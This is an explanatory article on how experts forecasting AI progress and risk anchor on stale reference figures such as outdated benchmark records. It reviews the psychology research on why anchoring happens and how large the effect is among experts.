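# Anchoring on earlier figures when experts forecast AI capabilities and risks

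## What is anchoring, and when is a reference number stale?

Anchoring is the tendency for people's numerical estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. People who have just considered a high number tend to give higher estimates than people who have just considered a low one, and this can happen even when the number is irrelevant to the question. Anchoring matters for forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters have usually seen an earlier figure, and figures in AI go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys, along with framing effects (answers that shift with the wording of a question) and selection bias.

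Suppose a researcher asks a forecaster to predict the best score any AI system will reach on a hard mathematics test by the end of next year. The form gives the best score so far as 40%, but nobody has updated it since a system released last month scored 60%. The forecaster, unaware of the newer score, expects a gain of 20 points and answers 60%, which unintentionally predicts no progress.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which something close to this happened. The survey was part of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public a handful of forecasting questions about once a month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted how long a software task AI models could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured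 by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecasts for the end of December were 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public, so a model had already passed the public's median with more than seven months to go.

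We cannot tell from those medians whether the 1.5-hour figure lowered anyone's forecast, because a panelist who expected the record to double by December would have answered 3 hours without anchoring.

### How AI forecasters come to see numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes expert elicitation as a family of formal methods for collecting experts' judgements and combining them into probabilities with stated uncertainty. Researchers use it where measurements are scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used it to estimate the probability that a cybercrime group would successfully develop and deploy malware. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest hacking task that an imaginary language model could solve, asked for an estimate, and repeated the question with harder tasks.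 The experts looked into the question and discussed it, mainly to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. Nobody pressed them to agree, and the researchers combined their estimates mathematically.

The hacking tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest Cybench task and about 25 hours on the hardest. FrontierMath, another benchmark that forecasters often encounter, consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score that any AI system has reached by a given date. The date is part of the definition, though people often leave it out in conversation.

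A reference number is any figure that survey organisers supply with a question, such as the state of the art, a past value of some statistic or someone's earlier forecast. LEAP panelists receive background information and historical data with each question. In the FrontierMath question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the "historical baseline" was 19%, the share of problems that OpenAI's o4-mini had solved as of 16 April 2025. Because a record cannot get worse, the organisers raised any forecast below 19% to 19%, though checks of this sort affected fewer than 1% of all forecasts.

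*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) used a similar layout for a survey that drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Each benchmark question was followed by a note on human performance and then a list headed "End of 2024 AI State of the Art".

Printing such figures is useful because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no prior data to calibrate on. A cybersecurity specialist may know a great deal about malware but have no idea whether 35% on Cybench is a high score. Superforecasters, whom researchers have selected for exceptional accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, have the same difficulty, because their skill lies in weighing evidence that someone else has to supply. Most of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel had finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by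 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used an irrelevant number. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which people estimated percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, in front of each participant. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate for the African countries was 25% among participants whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

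An anchor is a number that a person sees or considers before giving an estimate, whether or not it is relevant. In this experiment, the anchors are 10 and 65. The anchoring effect is the resulting shift of estimates towards the anchor, measured against people who saw a different anchor or none. Because the effect is a difference between groups, we can't tell from one participant's answer of 25% how much the wheel influenced it.

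A gap of 20 percentage points is hard to compare with a gap of, say, 300 miles in guesses about the length of a river. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out a common scale. On their approach the anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

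For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved one for one with them.

The index depends on the choice of anchors. Replacing 65 with 95 would lower it to 20 / 85, or 0.24, even if the estimates stayed the same. To deal with this, Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a calibration group the questions without anchors. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. This made the anchors about equally extreme for every question, so they could pool the results across questions.

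With a calibration group, researchers can also measure the effect of each anchor separately. Suppose, for illustration, that people who had seen no wheel would have given a median of 35%. The low anchor would then have lowered estimates by 10 points out of a possible 25, an index of 0.40, and the high anchor would have raised them by 10 out of a possible 30, an index of 0.33. The same calculation works for a survey that prints only one reference number, as long as some respondents answer without seeing it.

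People can also generate their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little, so starting with the larger numbers led to higher estimates. Likewise, a forecaster who is shown no reference number may still anchor on a remembered score.

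### Irrelevant, current and stale anchors

*What have I just done?*, a later anchoring study, defines anchors as "relevant or irrelevant numbers that influence judgments". For AI forecasts, it helps to separate the relevant numbers that still hold from those that no longer do.

An irrelevant anchor, like the number on the wheel, carries no information about the quantity being estimated. A relevant and current anchor describes that quantity at the time the person answers, such as today's state of the art shown beside a question about next year's. A relevant but stale anchor was once accurate but no longer is. The 1.5-hour record in the LEAP survey was current on 20 April 2026 but stale by the evening of 8 May, while the survey was still open.

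Most laboratory work on anchoring uses irrelevant anchors. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical synthesis of the experiments, describes the standard case as a comparison with "a presumed-to-be arbitrary number". Because a wheel of fortune gives nobody a reason to revise a belief about the United Nations, experimenters can count the whole gap between the groups as error. With a relevant number, part of the gap would be ordinary learning. Someone who has no idea how well AI systems do on Cybench, and then reads that the record is 35%, should move their estimate towards 35%. An index of 0.36 is therefore too high for the wheel but might well be too low for a current benchmark score. Where people expect a quantity to multiply, a sensible index can exceed 1.

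According to the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people usually adjust from an anchor "when a relevant value is available", and this is one of several habits of thought that are usually effective. The wheel experiment tested the habit with an irrelevant number, which could not help people make a better estimate. AI surveys are much closer to the case the abstract describes, because their organisers choose reference numbers for their relevance, so the laboratory index is an uncertain guide to them.

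Reference numbers in this field go out of date quickly. Binksmith and colleagues told survey respondents that the state of the art on Cybench was 35%. They did not know while the survey was running that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. On FrontierMath, the record was 2% when the same survey opened. Three weeks later OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the organisers put the new record at 24%. The 19% that LEAP panelists saw lasted somewhat longer, but by 17 October 2025 the best single run stood at 29%, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) by Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark. As late as June 2026, Epoch AI's own page introducing FrontierMath still listed current models as solving less than 2% of the problems.

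Forecasts can also become stale. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Anyone who printed the 14% forecast beside a new question would be supplying a stale reference number.

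However, a newer figure does not always make an older one stale, because scores also depend on who ran the test and how. The 24% for FrontierMath was an estimate based on what OpenAI had reported about o3. The figure four months later, 19%, came from Epoch AI's own testing and was lower even though the models had not got worse. Before calling a reference number stale, forecasters have to compare it with a newer result obtained under the rules that will decide the question.

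### Baseline error and anchoring proper

A stale reference number can spoil a forecast in two ways, and people often call both anchoring. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews the results of the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, reports that respondents greatly underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies. One explanation it gives is that they "may have anchored on an already-outdated starting point", since the survey form gave a total that relied on an old figure for OpenAI. But a respondent who took that total to be current and multiplied it by a reasonable growth rate reasoned correctly from a wrong input.

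This is a baseline error: the error in a forecast that arises because the person wrongly believes a stale number to be current. The forecaster at the start of this section made one. She thought that the record was 40%, added the 20 points she expected, and arrived at 60%. Tell her that the record is now 60% and she will answer 80%. A fresh number cures the error completely, because her method was never at fault. (How much of the mistake in a starting figure ought to reappear in the forecast depends on how the forecaster projects growth.)

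In anchoring proper, an outdated number influences a forecaster who knows it is outdated. Imagine a second forecaster who has read about last month's result. He knows that the record is 60%, and he also expects a gain of 20 points. On a blank form he would have written 80%, but his form shows the old 40%, clearly dated, and he writes 73%. Telling him the current record wouldn't help, because he already knows it. If the median forecast were 80% in a group that never saw the old score and 73% in a group that did, the index for that single anchor would be (80 − 73) / (80 − 40), or about 0.18.

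The two errors look the same because both leave forecasts too close to the old number. To separate them, an experimenter has to control what people know as well as what they see. Everyone in the experiment would learn that the current record is 60%, and half of them would also see the old 40% figure, labelled as out of date. Any difference between the two groups' forecasts would then be due to anchoring. Comparing people who see only 40% with people who see only 60% is easier, but it can't separate the two errors. An ordinary survey with an old figure on the form can't either.

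Real forecasters will often fall somewhere between these two. Someone who saw 35% for Cybench in January 2025 may have suspected that the figure was old without knowing the new one. They would have to guess the present score before forecasting the future one, and the natural way to do that is to start at 35% and move up. If they adjust too little, as the students did with their multiplication, their guess about the present will already be too low. A current figure would correct most of that error, even though anchoring on the old figure partly caused it.

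## Why does a number on the page pull an estimate towards it?

Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations of anchoring. Which ones are right matters to survey organisers because the explanations imply different remedies.

Suppose a survey asks forecasters for the best score that any AI system will reach on a benchmark by the end of next year. Next to the question is an undated note, "best score so far: 35%". A forecaster who would have answered 70% without the note answers 60% after seeing it. Each explanation of anchoring has to account for this ten-point difference.

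### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by saying that people adjust too little from the anchor. Epley and Gilovich developed this idea in the 2000s, at first only for anchors that people supply themselves. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C and work down. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe the process as a loop in which a person checks whether the number in mind is plausible, moves it if it isn't, and repeats until a number passes. Because a range of numbers is plausible, the first to pass lies at the edge nearest the anchor.

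Suppose the forecaster considers anything from 60% to 80% plausible. With no earlier figure on the form, she answers 70%. If she starts from 35%, she adjusts upward and stops at 60%, the first value she finds plausible. If she starts from 100%, she adjusts downward and stops at 80%. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2019), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, add that people also stop early because they are reluctant to give answers that feel extreme.

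Some evidence for the loop comes from observing people while they make estimates. In a price-negotiation study that Röseler and colleagues describe, participants wrote down every step of their adjustment. The steps all went in one direction and became smaller. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, looked for physical signs of effort in 31 participants. The further an anchor lay from the true value, the longer people took to answer and the wider their pupils became. Adjustment would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of thinking about a strange number. Yu and colleagues also found that estimates lay further from more distant anchors. That result is harder to interpret, since *The Trouble with Deviation Scores* demonstrates that measures based on distance can rise merely because answers become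 more scattered.

An older objection concerns anchors that are already plausible. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point to an experiment in which people valued a house with a listing price of $74,900. The anchors ranged from $65,900 to $83,900, and higher anchors led to higher valuations. All of those prices were plausible, so if people adjust from an anchor only until they reach a plausible value, they should have stopped at once. The theory doesn't explain how far they would move after that.

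The most direct test is whether people with less time end up closer to the anchor, as they should if people move steadily away from it. Röseler and colleagues checked this in four studies with 898 participants in total. The studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data.

In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint of about half or double the true length. About half of them had roughly two minutes for the whole questionnaire, less than anyone had needed in a trial run. High hints produced estimates 1,629 km longer than low hints in the hurried group and 1,507 km longer in the unhurried group, and the gap between the groups was well within chance. In another study, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's set after seeing an answer that the researchers attributed to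 another participant. People with a limit of seven seconds took about four seconds per question, and the rest took about ten. Both groups anchored heavily, and the hurried group did not anchor significantly more.

The other two studies used unusual answer formats so that people could respond very quickly. In one, 290 people marked the distances between European cities on a sliding scale, with 4 to 22 seconds for each. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid. Neither study produced ordinary anchoring, and on the sliding scale high anchors led to lower estimates. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.09).

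We can't learn much about whether time pressure worsens anchoring from a study in which nobody anchors, so the evidence comes mainly from the river study and the seven-second study, which had 548 participants between them. Röseler and colleagues also acknowledge that hurried people may adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. They would discard the current model but keep the idea of adjustment, and they suggest that people move their estimates back and forth. Extra time would then add steps without taking the estimates further from the anchor. The result suggests that survey organisers are unlikely to reduce anchoring by telling respondents to take their time.

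### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that the anchor changes which evidence people think of. To decide whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, people imagine that the anchor is correct and search their memory for knowledge that fits. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may picture the whole north–south extent of the United States, while someone asked about 200 miles may picture only Louisiana. That knowledge then comes to mind more easily when they make their own estimate.

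On this view, the forecaster briefly imagines a year in which scores stay near 35%. She remembers benchmarks on which progress stalled and kinds of problem that AI systems keep getting wrong. Those memories are still fresh when she makes her own forecast, so 60% seems about right. She has reasoned from a lopsided sample of what she knows, rather than stopped too early.

If this is correct, an anchor should have little effect when the knowledge it brings to mind isn't relevant to the question. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether one dimension of a landmark, such as the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, was more or less than a given number of metres. Half of them then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension stayed the same, but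 only 0.24 apart when it changed. The difference is large, but each group had only about eight people.

Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, derived a subtler prediction from selective accessibility. Suppose people compare a city's average annual temperature with a high number, then estimate its average summer temperature. The comparison brings hot days to mind, but the summer question would do that anyway, so the high anchor should have no effect. A low anchor should still work because it brings cold days to mind. Their results supported the theory.

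Later tests have given the theory less support. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using what they considered a signature test of the mechanism and a fifth using another method, and none gave evidence for it. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník asked people to name an example of the relevant category right after the comparison, and the anchors did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. Harris and colleagues were more cautious because they concluded that some earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis.

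Yu and colleagues still think selective accessibility plays a role. In a larger experiment with 97 people, participants who had seen an anchor scanned product reviews and pictures faster and spent less time on the relevant areas. But faster scanning doesn't show that people were looking for evidence that favoured the anchor.

In the laboratory, experimenters make participants compare their answer with the anchor, whereas an AI survey usually just prints the reference number. A forecaster who never asks herself whether the score could be 35% has no reason to search for evidence supporting that figure.

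### Scale distortion

Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed that an anchor changes how people put their beliefs into numbers, but not the beliefs themselves. After people see a small number, larger numbers on the same scale seem even larger, so they choose a lower one to express the same impression. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's AI systems to do very well on a test, whether or not she sees an earlier score. If she has just seen an earlier score of 35%, a score of 60% already sounds like doing very well.

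The effect here depends on the number and its scale, so a score of 35% on some other test should have a similar effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) summarises the evidence for this. People's estimates of a camera's price shifted by similar amounts whether they had compared the anchor with the price of the camera or of a satellite navigation device. People who first estimate a raccoon's weight give lower estimates for a giraffe's. Selective accessibility can't easily explain the giraffe result, because nothing people remember about raccoons is evidence that giraffes are light.

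The distortion should fade once people consider another number on the same scale. To test this, Bahník had 512 people in Prague use an on-screen slot machine to generate a random number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, and say whether the object was smaller or larger than that number of metres. They then estimated the 13 sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised an estimate by about 234 metres, while the anchor for the preceding object had no clear effect.

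Anchoring can therefore occur without scale distortion, although Bahník notes that people may have formed their estimates during the comparisons or remembered the anchors later. The experiment doesn't rule out distortion in AI surveys, where the reference number usually appears beside the question.

### Numeric priming

The simplest explanation is that a number people have just seen stays active in memory and comes to mind as a possible answer, whatever it originally referred to. In support, Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that people's estimates shifted after they had merely copied out five pages of numbers. On this explanation, the forecaster would give the same lower answer if the form showed no score and 35 were just the question number.

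Numeric priming has the weakest support of the five explanations. It can't account for the Brandenburg Gate result, since the number was equally fresh for people who estimated the other dimension. If priming were the cause, the most recent number should have had the strongest pull in Bahník's experiment, but people followed one they had seen twelve questions earlier. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports small or no effects when people see a number without comparing it with anything. Röseler and colleagues add that an earlier finding about numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice did not replicate.

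### Reasonable inference

People may also follow an anchor because they take it as a hint. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners normally assume a speaker's remarks are relevant, and the psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to the judgments people make in experiments. The forecaster assumes that the organisers printed 35% because it is the current record. She had thought the record was higher, so she lowers her forecast. If the score is out of date, this is a baseline error.

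On this account, numbers that appear more informative should pull estimates more strongly. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that less informative anchors had less effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise reports weaker effects for random numbers.

The effect is weaker but still present, though. Bahník's participants watched a slot machine produce their anchors, and Strack and Mussweiler told theirs that the values were random, yet both groups anchored. Some people may disbelieve an experimenter who calls a number random, but disbelief is an unlikely explanation for someone who has just spun the wheels. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) explained anchoring to 78 people and asked them to resist it, and high anchors still led to significantly higher estimates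 on 14 of 17 questions.

### Can the explanations be combined?

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, compares the conditions under which anchoring grows or shrinks across the literature, since the theories disagree about those conditions. Anchoring is weaker when the anchor and the estimate concern different dimensions, which counts against numeric priming. It's also weaker when researchers pay people for accuracy or tell them whether the answer is above or below the anchor. Adjustment would explain both of these effects, because people who try harder or know which direction to adjust should move further from the anchor.

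However, experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others, so the metastudy varied the conditions within one research design. Mental load (a second demand on people's attention) made anchoring stronger, while payment and information about direction now made little or no difference. Overall, the results fitted adjustment and a newer noise account better than they fitted selective accessibility. The metastudy and the synthesis don't come from independent teams, as an earlier version of the synthesis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported both.

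The noise account comes from Lee and Morewedge (2022), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, they varied the size of the quantity being judged, such as the number of dots in an array. People judge larger quantities less precisely, so more answers seem plausible, and anchoring increased accordingly. This is consistent with adjustment. If a forecaster's plausible range is 60% to 80% and she stops adjusting at the edge nearest the anchor, her estimate is ten points from the middle of the range. If the range widens to 50% to 90%, her estimate is twenty points from the middle.

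Adjustment best fits the broad pattern, but it failed the test with time pressure. Mental load and time pressure should both cut adjustment short and so strengthen anchoring. Only mental load did so in these experiments, and Röseler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mental load had no effect. People probably do something like adjusting, but without moving steadily away from the number as Epley and Gilovich described. Reasonable inference probably adds to the pull whenever the number could be a hint. How much adjustment and inference each contribute is still unknown.

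### What if the forecaster knows that the score is a year old?

The explanations imply different answers if the form adds a note that the 35% is a year old. The table shows the answer each one implies, assuming the note leaves the forecaster's own view at 70%.

| Explanation | Answer with the note | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Still about 60% if she starts from 35% | Give her a current starting point, or have her work down from a high score as well |
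| Selective accessibility | Between 60% and 70% | Ask her for reasons why the score could be far from 35% |
| Scale distortion | About 60% | Ask for the answer in another unit, such as the date when a system will pass 70% |
| Numeric priming | About 60% | Leave the number off the form |
| Reasonable inference | About 70% | Print the date and explain why the figure is there |

The answer is least definite under selective accessibility, because Strack and Mussweiler expected people to search for supporting evidence only when an anchor is plausible. The forecaster may find a year-old record implausible as a forecast for next year, and then no one-sided evidence would come to mind. But Strack and Mussweiler allowed that people may then adjust from the anchor to the edge of what they find plausible, which would take her back to 60%. For plausible anchors, *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*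 (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) recommended "considering the opposite", the remedy in the table.

We would expect an honest date to remove the whole pull only if reasonable inference explains it. The noise account suggests that a date could even strengthen the pull. A forecaster who learns that the score is a year old, but not what has happened since, may become less sure of the current score. Her plausible range could widen to 50% to 90%, and if she still works up from 35%, she will stop at 50%. Lee and Morewedge did not test dated scores, so this is an extrapolation from their results. This possibility is a reason to print the current score along with the date of the old one.

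## How large is the pull, and are experts spared?

The average anchoring effect in experiments is large, and professionals show almost as much of it as everyone else. But the effect varies greatly between experiments, and it looks much smaller in several studies of real transactions and paid work.

### The average effect

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results, 1,280 of which compare people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one. The average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers within a group, with a slight correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group.

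Researchers like g because it puts miles, dollars and percentages on one scale, but we can't convert it back into points on a benchmark without knowing how much forecasters disagree. A g of 0.825 is a shift of about 8 percentage points if their forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and about 25 points if the standard deviation is 30.

In the Many Labs project, psychologists put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to around 5,000 people. The answers of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups were closer together than in the original experiment, but the standardised effect was larger. The answers may have varied less the second time, although the two teams also calculated the effect differently.

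The synthesis also reports an I² of 93.73%, which is the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain. Nearly all of the variation therefore reflects real differences between the experiments, such as their questions, anchors and participants. The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average, and the effect in a new experiment could fall well outside it. An AI survey differs from the typical experiment in most of the ways that could matter, so we shouldn't expect it to produce the average effect of 0.825.

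Schley and Weingarten's findings on when anchoring is weaker also don't show how strongly a benchmark score printed on a survey form would pull forecasts. The score isn't random and concerns the quantity that forecasters are estimating, which should strengthen the pull. But forecasters are rarely asked to compare their estimates with the score, which should weaken the pull. Nobody has worked out how these influences combine.

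*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* concludes that the size of the effect probably depends most on how informative the anchor seems and how extreme it is. More extreme anchors had larger effects. This matters for AI forecasting because the faster the field moves, the further an old score is from any sensible forecast. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so survey organisers probably can't prevent anchoring by moving the old score to an earlier page.

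Publication bias could also inflate the average, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish. Schley and Weingarten found a lot of publication bias, but the anchoring effect remained large after they corrected for it.

### Prices and court cases

Pooled effects are smaller in some areas. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a weaker effect than in anchoring experiments overall.

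The best-known study of this kind is *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy products, such as a bottle of wine, at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits then offered considerably more. A Swedish team later got similar results with a similar method. But when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis rolled dice in front of 79 students in Los Angeles and asked for selling prices, the dice had no detectable effect. The studies differed in both where the number came from and whether students were buying or selling, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

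Legal decisions are closer to expert forecasting because they require people to turn a lot of evidence into one number. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, who mostly set damages or prison terms in imaginary cases. The average effect was 0.91 standard deviations in experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one, and 0.58 in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor.

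The lower figure is more relevant to a survey that prints a single reference number, because the question there is how forecasts would differ without it. Comparing high anchors with low ones gives a larger figure partly because it combines an upward pull with a downward one. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap, which is that people without an anchor think of their own numbers and their answers become more scattered. Both figures are probably too high, since a statistical correction that fills in apparently missing weak results reduced them to 0.62 and 0.40.

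This collection also helps show whether a number can anchor people who aren't asked to compare it with their own view. In the experiments with a control group, reading a number shifted decisions as much as having to make that comparison (0.58 against 0.59). In the experiments with high and low anchors, the effect seemed larger with a comparison (1.06 against 0.78), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments that found little effect without a comparison used numbers unrelated to the question, whereas a damages claim is obviously relevant to the case. A printed benchmark score is more like the damages claim, so forecasters may well anchor on it even if nobody asks them to consider it.

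### Do professionals anchor less?

Bystranowski and colleagues expected legal professionals to anchor less than lay people, since they have training in ignoring irrelevant information and know what courts have awarded before. Professionals did show smaller effects on average, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. The average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people in experiments with a control group, and 0.84 and 0.94 in the others. The professional group included 244 law students among its 2,177 members, which may have hidden some of the benefit of experience.

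Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, got a similar result from studies of simulated bargaining. The correlation between the anchor and the outcome was about 0.5 overall. It was lower among experienced negotiators, but again the difference was not significant.

Knowledge of the quantity in question is different from professional experience, and the evidence on whether it reduces anchoring is mixed. In the metastudy, people who said they knew more about a topic anchored less. *50 Years of Anchoring* also lists knowledge among the factors that reduce the effect. But Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, combined 84 results and found stronger anchoring among people with knowledge of the subject. The average correlation was 0.401, which corresponds to a standardised effect of nearly 0.9, so unusually weak anchoring across the studies doesn't explain the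 different result.

Differences in what experts know may explain the disagreement. An experienced judge knows a great deal about sentencing, but that experience doesn't reveal a single correct sentence for a shoplifter. An AI researcher who has followed a benchmark closely may know its current record to the nearest point. That knowledge should keep the researcher from being swayed by an outdated record on the form, but it offers less protection when the researcher has to forecast the record three years ahead.

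### Estate agents, lawyers and software estimators

*Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987) reports the house-price experiment that Strack and Mussweiler later used against the adjustment theory. Estate agents and students toured a real house and received a packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price, which the researchers had altered.

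Kahneman (2011), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports an anchoring index of 41% for the real-estate agents and 48% for the students. With listing prices of $65,900 and $83,900, an index of 41% means that estimates of the same house's value differ by about $7,400. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the agents denied it, so asking experts whether they have anchored is a poor way to find out.

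*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment with even higher indices, 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. The paper suggests that the students had no idea what the properties were worth and deliberately used the listing price as a guide. That would have been sensible, because sellers know things about their houses that a visitor can miss, so part of each index is ordinary learning.

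In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals a criminal case and a suggested prison term. The suggestion came from an irrelevant source in one study, the researchers told participants it was random in another, and participants threw dice to get it in the third. Sentences moved towards the suggestion in all three studies, and neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

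The dice were loaded so that they always came to 3 or 9. According to Kahneman, participants who threw a 9 gave a shoplifter about eight months in prison on average, while those who threw a 3 gave her about five. The anchoring index is therefore (8 − 5) / (9 − 3), or 0.5.

The three studies had only 42, 39 and 52 participants. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effects at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations, but the margin of error for the dice study runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. The direction of the effect is fairly secure because it appeared in all three studies, but its size is uncertain. Participants also faced no consequences for the sentences they chose, because the cases were imaginary.

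In experiments reported in *Numerical Anchors and Their Strong Effects on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Løhre and Jørgensen (2016) asked about 400 software professionals to estimate how much work a project would take. Anchors strongly shifted the estimates, and the anchor's precision and the credibility of its source made little difference.

In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) studied the question outside the laboratory. They paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the work needed for five software projects. Some companies received the original specification. Others received an altered one that, for example, mentioned how little work had gone into the system being replaced, or that the client expected an unrealistically low cost. The effects were much smaller than those of similar changes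 in laboratory experiments.

The pull also appears small in house sales. Across more than 14,000 actual sales, setting the asking price of an average home 10 to 20% too high raised the final price by only $117 to $163. If buyers had followed the asking price even half as closely as Northcraft and Neale's agents did, the difference would have been thousands of dollars. The comparison is a little unfair, because an excessive asking price also puts off some buyers who might have bid the price up. At an auction of 1,477 classic cars, bids moved with the price of the unrelated car sold just before, but the standardised effect was only about 0.2.

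So the large effects come mostly from experiments where people make quick judgements with little at stake. A company that will have to deliver the software has reasons to work through the specification in detail, so an irrelevant number may affect its estimate less. Most AI surveys fall between the two. Panelists know the subject and may do some research, but they often answer many questions in one sitting and lose little if they're wrong.

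### Peer reviewers and their first scores

In all of these studies, someone else supplied the number. A forecaster who returns to a question after several months may instead anchor on their own previous answer. Peer reviewers at scientific conferences are in a similar position because they score a paper, read the authors' reply, and may then revise the score. Authors often complain that reviewers hardly change their scores.

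Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial to test whether anchoring makes reviewers keep low scores after authors reply. Comparing scores before and after the reply would not have isolated anchoring, because a reviewer who keeps a low score may have found the reply unconvincing or may be punishing the authors for the original mistake. The researchers therefore needed a serious error that they could correct completely and that wasn't the authors' fault.

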